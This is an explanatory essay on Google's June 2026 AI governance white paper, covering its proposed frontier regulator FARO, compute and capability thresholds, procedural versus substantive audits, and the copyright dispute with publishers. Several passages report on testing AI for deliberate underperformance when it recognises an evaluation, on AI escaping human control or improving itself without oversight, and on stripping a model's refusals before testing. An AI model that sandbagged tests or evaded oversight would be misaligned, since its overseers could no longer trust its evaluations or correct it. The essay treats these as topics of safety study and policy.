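# Google's June 2026 AI governance paper: an independent regulator for frontier AI and a "value exchange" with publishers

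## What Google published in June 2026

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* is a 21-page white paper on how the United States should regulate artificial intelligence. Google released it on 25 June 2026 and wrote it for federal policymakers in Congress, the White House and the agencies. It covers two subjects that are usually debated separately. One is the danger that the most capable AI models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The other is the everyday use of AI, including a long dispute between AI companies and the publishers, musicians and artists whose work the companies use to build their models.

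Before Google's paper came out, OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were also circulating a bipartisan draft bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI: a markup*.

### A new regulator for some AI, existing law for the rest

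Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, introduced the white paper in a short blog post. Walker wrote that the debate had become stuck in a false choice between over-regulation and no regulation. Google proposes dividing AI into two parts and governing each differently.

Google proposes creating a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, to regulate frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time. The FARO would be a private body that the AI industry pays for and a federal agency oversees. It would set safety standards and check that companies follow them. One precedent Google cites is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

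Below the frontier is what Google calls widely deployed AI: chatbots and other everyday applications that run on less capable models. Here Google wants no new regulator. If something is illegal to do without AI, the reasoning goes, it is illegal to do with AI, so a company that defrauds its customers through a chatbot is already breaking the law. Government should apply the laws it has, amend them where they fall short, and judge AI by its outputs, leaving the engineering alone. Google sets out six areas for this treatment:

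- On work, government should gather better data on what AI does to jobs, help to fund training that employers run, and strengthen unemployment insurance if the evidence shows that AI is putting people out of work.
- On children, federal law should make chatbots remind young users that they are not talking to a person, filter out sexual and romantic content, drop game-like rewards, and respond to questions about suicide or self-harm with crisis resources.
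- On energy, Congress should speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, while the companies that run data centers pay for the power and infrastructure they need.
- On provenance (where a piece of content came from), Congress should require generative AI services to put watermarks and tamper-resistant metadata into what they produce.
- On copyright, training AI models on public web pages should remain lawful without payment, website owners should have a simple way to refuse, and enforcement should aim at outputs that copy a particular work.
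- On privacy, government should build on existing law and encourage tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, with which people can prove a fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without handing over the data behind it.

"Existing law" describes this list only loosely. The items on children and watermarks would both be new federal mandates, and Google objects only to new regimes that would "duplicate or conflict with existing law". Google owns SynthID, the watermark it gives Congress as an example. It asks for the least change on copyright. The one new statute it supports in that area would protect people's voices and likenesses against unauthorized digital copies, and it wants courts and legislators to keep the law on AI training as Google understands it.

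### What the headlines suggested

Press Gazette, a British publication about journalism, covered the white paper four days later, on 29 June. Brooker (2026) opened the article, *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, by reporting that Google was exploring value exchange models with publishers and had accepted the need for independent regulation of AI.

A reader in a hurry could join those two points and conclude that Google wants an independent regulator to settle its disputes with publishers. It does not. FARO would deal with what frontier models can do in cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its members would be the companies that develop such models. Copyright comes seven pages after the membership rules, among the policies for widely deployed AI. The only intellectual property that Google mentions in the chapter on FARO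 belongs to the AI companies themselves, whose audit reports would stay confidential partly in order to protect it. (The Press Gazette article also refers to annual "government audits". In the white paper independent auditors do this work and report to FARO.)

One of the people Brooker interviewed, Barry Adams, did connect the two subjects. Adams, who founded a conference on search for news publishers, suggested that an American oversight body might help keep groups such as SPUR from getting the most they can out of AI companies. SPUR is a coalition on licensing standards whose members include the Guardian, the Financial Times and the BBC. Adams suggested this could happen indirectly, if Europe copied a light American regime. FARO itself would have no say over what anyone pays for news.

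In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) objects that by sorting harms into exceptional and familiar ones, Google steers lawmakers toward the first kind. Gondwe gives the example of a local newsroom that loses visits and advertising income when search engines and chatbots summarize its reporting. Nobody has clearly copied any one article, so there may be no violation to act on under existing law. Walker responded to this kind of worry in a July interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), calling the everyday issues "fairly traditional questions" for which bodies of law already exist and need updating.

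Gondwe has the stronger argument about the newsroom, because a law cannot help the newspaper unless it forbids what is hurting it. But the example supports changing copyright or competition law, or using a regulator that already knows the market, rather than giving the matter to FARO, whose staff would be experts on weapons and hacking. Britain's competition authority is such a regulator, and that same June it required Google to let websites opt out of AI features in search.

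The Press Gazette headline is also worded inaccurately. It puts "new value exchange" in quotation marks, but the phrase appears nowhere in the white paper, and Google never writes that it accepts a need for one. Google writes that, like other platforms, it is "exploring new types of partnership and value-exchange models". A value exchange here is whatever a publisher gets, in visits, money or other benefits, for letting a platform use its content. Google comes closest to accepting a need for one when it writes that AI companies "should recognize rights holders' desires to find beneficial pathways". Google acknowledges there that publishers and artists want something, but does not agree that anyone owes it to them.

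This passage of the white paper links to Erickson's post on Google's public policy site, *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. The post uses the same wording as the white paper, "new types of partnership and value-exchange models", and doesn't contain the headline's phrase either. Google was already using this wording in July 2025, when Dataconomy's *Google now wants to pay publishers for their content* (2025) quoted it from Google's AI website. Google also uses it on a page about its data partnerships. So the wording is no evidence that Google changed its position in June 2026.

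Other outlets covering the same page of the white paper led instead with fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without permission or payment. In the search-marketing press, Search Engine Journal published *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper*, and in the music trade press, Complete Music Update published *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026). These headlines are closer to the text. Google treats fair use as settled, calling training "legally protected", and treats the partnerships as something it is trying out. The law may not be settled, since Complete Music Update counts dozens of American lawsuits that depend on this question.

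### Three uses of one news article

"Using" a web page can mean at least three things in this dispute, and Google takes a different position on each. Suppose a small-town newspaper reports on a Tuesday morning that the council has voted to close the public swimming pool.

The oldest use is indexing. Googlebot, Google's program for fetching web pages automatically, finds the article by following a link from the newspaper's home page. Google downloads the text and pictures, works out what the page is about and stores the results in its index, a very large database. If other sites have reprinted the article, Google groups the copies and picks one to show. According to Google's *How Search works*, no page is guaranteed a place in the index, and nobody can pay for more frequent crawling or a higher rank. On Tuesday evening a resident searches for the name of the pool, sees the headline and clicks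 on it. In return for letting Google copy the page, the newspaper gets a visit from a reader who sees its advertisements and may subscribe.

On Wednesday another resident asks an AI chatbot whether the pool is closing. The model behind the chatbot finished training months ago, so it has no information about Tuesday's vote. The system searches for current documents, retrieves the newspaper's article and adds the text to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes a two-sentence answer based on the article, perhaps with a link underneath. This process is called grounding. The resident has the facts and may see no reason to click, even though the answer would have been out of date or wrong without the newspaper's work.

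Some months later, Google may use the same article to train a new version of Gemini, its family of AI models. During training, the model processes enormous quantities of text and predicts what comes next, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The article is one document among billions and changes those numbers very slightly. The finished model contains no file of the article that anyone could open, but models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and Google mentions technical safeguards against this. Training on the article does not cause the new model to show users a link to the newspaper.

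A company can record which articles it used to ground an answer, but it is very hard to say what one article among billions contributed to training. This probably helps explain which uses Google is willing to discuss paying for. Its fair use argument is about training, while the pilot it describes is about grounding and is for websites whose content "meaningfully contributes to the freshness and factuality" of AI answers. Google already has deals to pay for specialized, non-public content, which a crawler cannot simply collect from the open web. In the white paper, it offers no payment for training on the newspaper's public article, only a way to refuse.

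That control is Google-Extended, a label that a site can put in its robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers what they may fetch or use. The label does not correspond exactly to the three uses. Google presents it in the white paper as a control over "model development", but Erickson explains that it covers both training future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps. It does not affect whether a page appears in Google Search, as Search Engine Journal reported when Google clarified its documentation, and other controls cover the AI summaries inside Search.

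### Promises, recommendations and experiments

Search Engine Journal described the white paper's positions on copyright as "policy positions, not product commitments", and noted that Google gave no programs, terms or timelines. Google's few firm promises are all in other areas. It promises to share detailed data on how people use its AI tools and to help the government improve its patchy labor statistics. It restates a pledge to replenish more water than its sites consume by 2030, and it has signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which aims to keep the costs of data centers off household electricity bills. Four weeks after the white paper came out, the promise to share usage data led to a first study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 million de-identified interactions with Google's AI products.

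Most of the rest is advice to government, some of it firmer than the rest. Google says Congress "should require" watermarks and federal law "should mandate" protections for children, but it only suggests that policymakers "consider" FARO. Until national standards are ready, it writes, frontier companies "could" hire independent auditors to check each year whether they have followed their own safety procedures. Google does not promise to hire an auditor itself, and Walker calls the audits voluntary.

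The value-exchange models are in the weakest category, the things Google says it is exploring. In the June white paper, Google did not specify who was eligible for the grounding pilot or how much it paid. The experiment had grown by September, when Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google had been quietly expanding a paid licensing scheme.

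## Which AI counts as "frontier", and what depends on the answer

Under Google's proposal, a company that has developed a frontier model would become a member of FARO, attest before each major release that it had followed its own published safety framework, and undergo outside audits. A company whose models all fall below the frontier would be subject only to ordinary law. Google proposes an initial rule for telling the two apart and a second rule to replace it later.

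### Counting operations

As a starting rule, Google suggests treating a model as frontier if its training took 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or a hundred trillion trillion. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Google writes that a FLOP count alone is "both over- and under-broad in assessing risks", and it uses the number only because other regulations already use it as a placeholder.

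Outsiders usually estimate the total with a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split their training text. The 6 is the work per parameter for each token: about two operations to make a prediction and four more to calculate how the parameter should change. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N counts only the active ones. For a model with 300 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is:

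C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

This model is 28% below the threshold. Training it on another 16 trillion tokens would put it over, but its skill at hacking or biology would not suddenly change at that point.

The formula covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that developers now rely heavily on later stages and on text generated by other models. The developer in the example might spend a further 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a computer adjusts it according to its scores. If those operations counted, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 and the model would be frontier. Google does not specify whether they count. It also does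 not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model gets some of the benefit of the larger model's computation, but that computation appears only in the larger model's total.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published training data of a kind that AI companies rarely share (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The data make the line of 10^26 operations look badly placed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, so the totals are not low because later stages of training were left out.

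In the same thread, however, Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, observed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. In that case Anthropic would still belong to FARO, because one frontier model is enough to make a company a member. But the attestation before release applies to each "materially new frontier model", so on compute alone Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without one. A rival that trained just as efficiently and never built a larger model would stay outside FARO.

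Anthropic draws a similar conclusion about its own models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models. He also said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed California's law on frontier AI.

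The totals are low partly because developers get more out of each operation than they used to. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired the published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year, trained the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12, and better designs had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The largest of these training runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of Google's threshold, so the multiples may differ for large models.

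A fixed compute threshold is also becoming too broad, because more developers can afford to cross it as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt even more of the efficient models that Anthropic describes.

Anthropic (2026), by contrast, proposed in June a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, the figure in the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The model in the worked example is seven times over that threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that it is far too low. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety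 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that small developers would find the costs hardest to bear, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The same article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs.

Anthropic's disclosure four days later makes 10^27 a poor guide to the frontier, at least for Claude. Sacks is right that the lower threshold would cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. However, the financial conditions in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt a typical start-up, along with any small group that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

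There is still a good case for keeping a compute threshold, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to select models for notification and closer testing, then choosing safety measures based on the test results. Google wants a capability standard to "replace" the compute threshold. It would do better to keep both, using a low compute threshold to select models for testing and the test results to determine which are frontier.

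### Measuring what a model can do

FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would provide the replacement. The replacement would assess whether a model can "meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks" or give "expert-level assistance" in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tools that threaten national security or public safety.

This is much closer to what people fear, but the wording is vague. A cheap chatbot that writes a convincing email to trick an employee out of a password has arguably meaningfully facilitated a cyberattack, so the cyber half could cover models that Google plainly regards as everyday AI. The weapons half sets a higher bar. For both halves, testers would need a baseline. They could, for instance, compare novices who attempt a task using the model with novices who have only a search engine. They would also have to decide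 whether to remove the model's refusals before testing, as a determined attacker would try to do.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a different test in July 2026 as part of a plan for a standards body much like FARO. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would class a model as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks, which the body would choose and regularly update. The body would then assess the qualifying models for dangerous skills. So a model could count as frontier under Hassabis's test because of its strong general abilities, while Google's standard would depend directly on whether the model is good at helping with attacks.

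Both tests have an advantage over any measure of pretraining, the first stage of training, because such a measure misses gains from later stages. Radar Digital gives the example of three older Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Because of their later training, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

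However, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025. If a regulator set its threshold at the top score of one autumn, ordinary products would soon exceed it.

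Hassabis proposes to keep updating the thresholds, which could mean two things. The standards body might replace an outdated test but keep the required level of ability the same. Or it might raise that level as the leading models improve, so that only the few newest models ever qualify. Ho and colleagues' statistical method makes the first option practical, because it puts models on one scale even when they were given different tests. Hassabis writes that the thresholds should "keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", which sounds more like the second.

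### Four hard cases

A Chinese company might release an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, three months behind the best American models. If the company trained it as efficiently as Anthropic trained most of its models, its training compute could fall under 10^26 operations, and an American regulator would have trouble checking the figure anyway. Hassabis says the benchmark test should apply to open and closed models from any country. But at 14 points of progress a year, a three-month lag is 3.5 points, so the model could miss a bar set close behind the leaders and be exempt, even though it was as capable as models that had needed a review three months earlier. Google's capability standard handles this case best, because a model that can help with a cyberattack is no less dangerous for being three months behind. But once people have downloaded the parameters, the standard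 can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can remove the model's refusals and run it anywhere.

A model that never leaves the company is harder for a different reason. Google makes membership depend on having "developed" a frontier model, so an unreleased one would count, and the developer's safety framework would have to include security for its unreleased parameters. But the attestation comes before release, and Hassabis's review takes place up to 30 days before release, so a model used only for the company's own research would never reach either. Kaplan says the danger here is recursive self-improvement without human oversight, meaning AI that builds better AI while people lose track. Neither of Google's two lists of dangerous abilities includes skill at AI research, which is also difficult to judge from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic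 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, extensive access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A university laboratory might train a small model on biological data alone, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The approximation gives 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/1,600 of the threshold. The model would fail most general benchmarks because it cannot write an essay or fix a program, and Hassabis mentions academia and start-ups as typical of those who would be exempt. Yet it might be very good at designing a virus. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the abilities which speed up drug discovery can also make it cheaper to develop dangerous viruses. Google's capability standard could cover the model, provided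 that "expert-level assistance" includes designs that only a trained biologist could use. The university would then belong to an industry regulator alongside Google and OpenAI, and "frontier" would mean "dangerous" rather than "most capable". Danger is probably the better thing to regulate, but FARO's fees and procedures would have to suit members of very different sizes.

In the last case, the model stays the same but gains new tools. A mid-range model can explain in general terms how hackers break into a network. Someone then connects it to a command line, a vulnerability scanner and a store of notes, and lets it try thousands of times. Its training compute has not changed. A capability test would reveal the danger only if the testers had supplied similar tools, so a workable standard has to specify the tools and number of attempts, and regulators have to repeat the test as the tools improve.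 Google refers simply to "a model's ability" and ties membership to the model's developer, but the person who added the tools might be a customer in another country. If the model stays below the frontier, the matter falls to ordinary criminal law, which can punish the attacker afterwards.

### Why only the frontier would get a new regulator

Google's reasons for having two tracks are scattered through the white paper. Put in order, with the second supplied because the checks before release make little sense without it, they are:

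1. The most capable models create dangers to national security that weaker models do not.
2. Some of those dangers are so severe that somebody has to check a model before its release, since a lawsuit afterwards would come too late.
3. Government on its own is too slow to do this and cannot easily hire the experts.
4. The everyday harms of AI are mostly ones that the law already forbids, or could forbid after an amendment.
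5. An unnecessary regulator is costly, because it delays useful products.

The biology model and the model with added tools both count against the first premise as Google words it, but they do not refute the underlying idea that a few abilities are dangerous enough to need special treatment. Google is also inconsistent about what the two tracks divide. It describes the everyday track in one place as covering applications built on "models at lower levels of capability", and in another as covering "everyday uses of AI". These differ because a company can put its most capable model into a chatbot that helps children with their homework. Google's proposal works better if the tracks divide risks rather than models. FARO would then regulate what the homework chatbot could tell a terrorist, and ordinary law would govern how it treats the child.

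The second premise is the most convincing, because nobody can meaningfully compensate the victims of an epidemic. Anthropic's June proposal also concentrates on harms that are severe and "difficult to reverse". Google itself weakens the third premise by suggesting that a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could "promptly" write the capability standard. The fifth premise is true of regulators in general, and its weight depends on whether the fourth is right.

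Google's rule for the everyday track, to "address outputs, not inputs", has advantages. A rule about results doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, and it applies equally to a biased loan officer and a biased program.

Google does not apply the principle consistently, and strict consistency would be odd. The 10^26 threshold measures inputs, and FARO would inspect procedures long before any harm occurred. Even on the everyday track, Google wants design rules for children's chatbots, such as a ban on game-like rewards. Google therefore treats the principle as a presumption, which it drops when the harm is grave or the victims are young. It keeps the presumption for copyright, where the inputs are other people's work and a focus on outputs exempts training itself. This serves Google's interests as a company that trains models, but that does not make its legal argument wrong.

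### Harms without a single culprit

Gondwe disputes the fourth premise, arguing that most existing laws require somebody to identify a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution. With AI, the harm may be spread over several companies, data sources and human decisions, and may build up so slowly that nobody can say when it began. Besides the local newsroom, Gondwe gives the example of a workplace where managers use software to rank applicants, assign shifts, monitor performance and recommend dismissals. Each decision looks minor, and a worker who contests one may fail, but together they shift power from the staff to the employer.

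Gondwe also thinks that regulators who focus on outputs ask too few questions, and that they should examine issues beyond individual bad answers: who controls the data, whether people can appeal an automated decision, how AI changes competition, and whether creators can bargain as a group.

Google can reply that existing law is broader than this. American employment law lets workers challenge a hiring test because of its statistical effect on a group, without having to identify a single prejudiced decision. Competition law deals with the state of a whole market. Where a gap remains, Congress can amend the law once there is evidence of harm, as Google already proposes for unemployment insurance. Google also admits that AI raises new questions under old laws, including how to determine intent and who is responsible. But a regulator for gradual harms in general would have no clear limits, since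 almost every successful technology takes business from somebody.

This is a fair answer to the claim that the law cannot deal with gradual harm, but it is weaker on timing. Google closes the white paper with the Collingridge dilemma about controlling technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time the effects are obvious, people depend on it and it is hard to change. Google concludes that government should rely on data rather than guesswork. It does not propose to wait for a catastrophe with frontier AI. For everyday AI, however, relying on data means waiting, and Gondwe worries that by the time a pattern is visible, the technology may be too deeply embedded to challenge.

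The difference in severity justifies some difference in treatment. A town can survive the loss of its newspaper, and Congress has time to study the problem before it acts. But waiting for evidence before amending the law only works if someone outside the industry can get that evidence. A newspaper can count the visits it has lost, but it can't see how often AI answers drew on its reporting or how many readers of those answers would otherwise have clicked. The companies that run the search engines and chatbots hold most of those records. Google's promise to share usage data concerns jobs, and it makes no similar promise to publishers in the white paper.

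## The proposed regulator: members, powers and audits

Google sets out its design for FARO in two pages of the white paper. FARO would be a self-regulatory organization, the usual name for an industry-funded regulator under government supervision. Google lists several American bodies as models, including FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers; the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the power grid; and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies.

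### Members, money and staff

The membership would be small because it would include only developers of frontier models, not businesses that build products on another company's model. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects a body of this kind to have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. Google links to this article in its white paper, which leaves open several questions that Thomas answers.

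With the industry's money, FARO could offer market-rate salaries and compete with AI companies for experts. Google does not say how the fees would be calculated, which matters because FARO would have so few members. If twelve members split a budget of $120 million equally, each would pay $10 million, which Google could easily afford but a university laboratory with a single dangerous biology model could not. Fees that rose with revenue would be affordable for the laboratory, but FARO would then depend on its two or three richest members for most of its income.

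FARO's employees could hold security clearances. Someone judging whether a model's advice on nerve agents is dangerous may need to know which parts of the subject are secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI officials of the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, says clearances solve only part of the problem. It notes that FINRA's examiners have never had to guard findings that were themselves important to national security. A body that tested every leading model before release would routinely produce such findings, and foreign spies would badly want them. Google does not discuss how FARO would protect itself.

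Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board and balance safety and security against "bold innovation and speed to market in a global race". Thomas would give every member company a seat and let the supervising agency approve the independent directors. If a dozen companies had seats, an independent majority would require at least 13 independent directors, making an unwieldy board of at least 25.

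Google names the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the Department of Energy as candidates for the supervising agency but doesn't choose among them. Commerce contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Google wants to involve in defining frontier models. Energy oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The Treasury has long experience with banks and, since June, has been responsible for setting up a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Thomas would rather create a new agency, as Congress did for the stock market in 1934.

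Google also hopes that other governments will sign reciprocity agreements to recognize FARO's verifications automatically, so that a developer could sell a model in Seoul or London without a second round of checks. The Council on Foreign Relations authors expect allies to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. In its early years, FARO would mostly check whether companies had followed their own procedures, so a foreign government that recognized its verification would be relying on rules that an American company had written for itself.

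Google leaves four large matters open:

- **The board majority.** Google does not specify whether independent directors would outnumber the industry's representatives.
- **The fees.** Members might pay equal shares, or pay according to revenue, computing power or the number of models they release.
- **The penalties.** Google wants FARO to be able to "enforce" safety measures but mentions no fine, suspension or expulsion. Thomas proposes fines, the temporary suspension of a model and, in extreme cases, a ban on operating.
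- **The power to block a release.** FARO would "verify" a company's safety practices before launch, but Google does not explain what would happen if the company failed.

### What a company's own framework looks like

Until national standards exist, FARO's work would depend on documents that the companies write. Google wants every frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework should define levels of risk and the safeguards for each, describe how the company secures unreleased model weights (parameters), include a plan for critical incidents, and establish internal oversight. Most leading companies already have a similar framework.

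Google's own version is Google DeepMind's 20-page *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, dated 17 April, is the latest on Google DeepMind's list of editions, and was still the newest on 23 September according to Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The framework covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs; and a combined category of AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control.

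For each kind of risk, Google DeepMind defines at least one critical capability level, a point at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind also defines lower, tracked levels for weapons and for loss of control. An alert threshold just below each critical level is meant to give staff time to prepare.

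Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind staff run "early warning evaluations". They try to give the model the tools and computing power an attacker might use. If the model has reached a critical level, they develop safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts and checking users' identities. They then write a safety case, which is an argument, open to assessment by others, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body decides whether the risk is acceptable.

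The process is detailed but leaves Google DeepMind plenty of discretion. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". When it judges the risk of releasing a model, it may consider what rival models can already do, reasoning that one more model adds little danger if a competitor already sells an equally capable one with weak safeguards. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if the protection matches what others give to similar models. Each judgment is sensible for a single company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind recognizes a version of this problem, writing that some safeguards are of limited use to society unless the whole industry adopts them, which is also a good argument for a common regulator.

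The framework is strong on risk levels and security but weaker on the other items in the white paper's list of contents. It has one paragraph on internal governance and mentions incident response only in passing. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind reviews its own adherence at least once a year. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the government.

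Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes independent external tests of the model's abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers whether the model recognized it was being tested and underperformed on purpose. But an audit of the company would also check whether it ran every test it had promised and whether the right people approved the release.

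### One model's route through the process

Suppose a company called Aldine trains a model, Aldine 3, with 2 × 10^26 operations. In its published safety framework, Aldine promises to test each new model on problems about planning biological experiments. If a model scores above 60%, Aldine will add safeguards and ask its safety committee to approve the release.

Training ends in January. In February, Aldine's staff run the test and the model scores 52%. Under the framework, they don't have to do anything more about biology.

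In March, Aldine gives FARO the attestation that Google's design requires, a formal statement that it has adhered to its published framework and applied "appropriate standards for testing and risk mitigation". Google does not specify who would sign the attestation, what evidence Aldine would attach, how long before release FARO would need to receive it or the penalty for a false statement. Under American securities law, by contrast, the chief executive of a listed company must personally certify its accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. An attestation to FARO would be worth much more with a named signatory and a comparable penalty.

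Aldine 3 is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so Aldine also notifies the federal government. Google says companies should give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security, as provided in the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models need special handling, using classified tests of their skill at cyberattacks. A developer may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

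FARO would add to this program without replacing it. Government testers could try out Aldine 3 itself, while FARO would examine Aldine's statement about it, at least in the procedure Google describes for the early years.

Aldine releases its model, Aldine 3, in April. In November, an independent auditor begins checking a year of records against the framework, and sends the report to FARO in January. By then, people have been using Aldine 3 for nine months and Aldine has updated it several times. Writers for the Council on Foreign Relations warn that certifying a system at a single point in time fails if the system changes between measurements. The annual audit could show whether Aldine had tested the updates, but it would come too late to prevent harm from the original release.

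### Passing one audit and failing the other

The November audit is a procedural audit, which checks whether a company followed its own published safety procedures. Aldine passes because the auditor finds that it ran the biology test on the right date, recorded the score correctly and was allowed to skip the committee meeting, since its score of 52% was below 60%.

A substantive audit would check whether the model or the company met an outside safety standard. Suppose FARO later adopts a standard for biology tests that requires testers to remove the model's refusals, then connect it to scientific software and allow it 100 attempts at each problem. Aldine 3 scores 81% under these conditions, well above the level at which FARO requires safeguards, and Aldine has none. Aldine fails this audit. Every record it gave the first auditor was accurate, but the test it had promised to run was too easy.

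Conversely, a company with a harmless model could fail a procedural audit but pass a substantive one if it forgot to hold a committee meeting that its framework requires.

Procedural audits therefore give a company's lawyers a reason to keep its framework vague, because each added promise is another way to fail. A company can also weaken a promise before releasing a model and pass the audit under the new wording. Competition can tempt companies to weaken their promises. Thomas reports that Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in making commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Google's list of required contents would stop a company from leaving out a subject, but the company could still set itself a low standard on it.

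Still, there are good reasons to begin with procedures. Nobody can audit against a standard that doesn't exist, and the Council on Foreign Relations authors agree that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outside reviews would make companies more likely to keep to their frameworks and would reassure people inside and outside the company. Even an audit of paperwork would catch a company that had skipped its own tests to meet a launch date.

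California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already takes a similar approach. As Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. One purpose is to give lawmakers evidence for later rules. Google's audits would give lawmakers less of this evidence because the reports would go confidentially to FARO.

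The choice of auditor would also have to change over time. Google suggests "well-established professional audit organizations", which are good at checking records and approvals but less obviously qualified to judge whether a virology test is hard enough. Because the technology is complex and the risks are new, *Third-party compliance reviews* leaves open which organizations, or combinations of them, would be best suited to do even the procedural work.

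The main danger is that the temporary reliance on procedural audits alone becomes permanent. Google says that FARO "could" require substantive audits "in the longer term", once it has adopted benchmarks and technical standards, but gives no date. The companies facing those audits would also sit on the board that decides when the standards are ready. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a date after which a procedural audit alone would not be enough.

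### Three protections for the audited company

Google wants three protections built into the audits. Each has a legitimate purpose, and each would also keep something from view.

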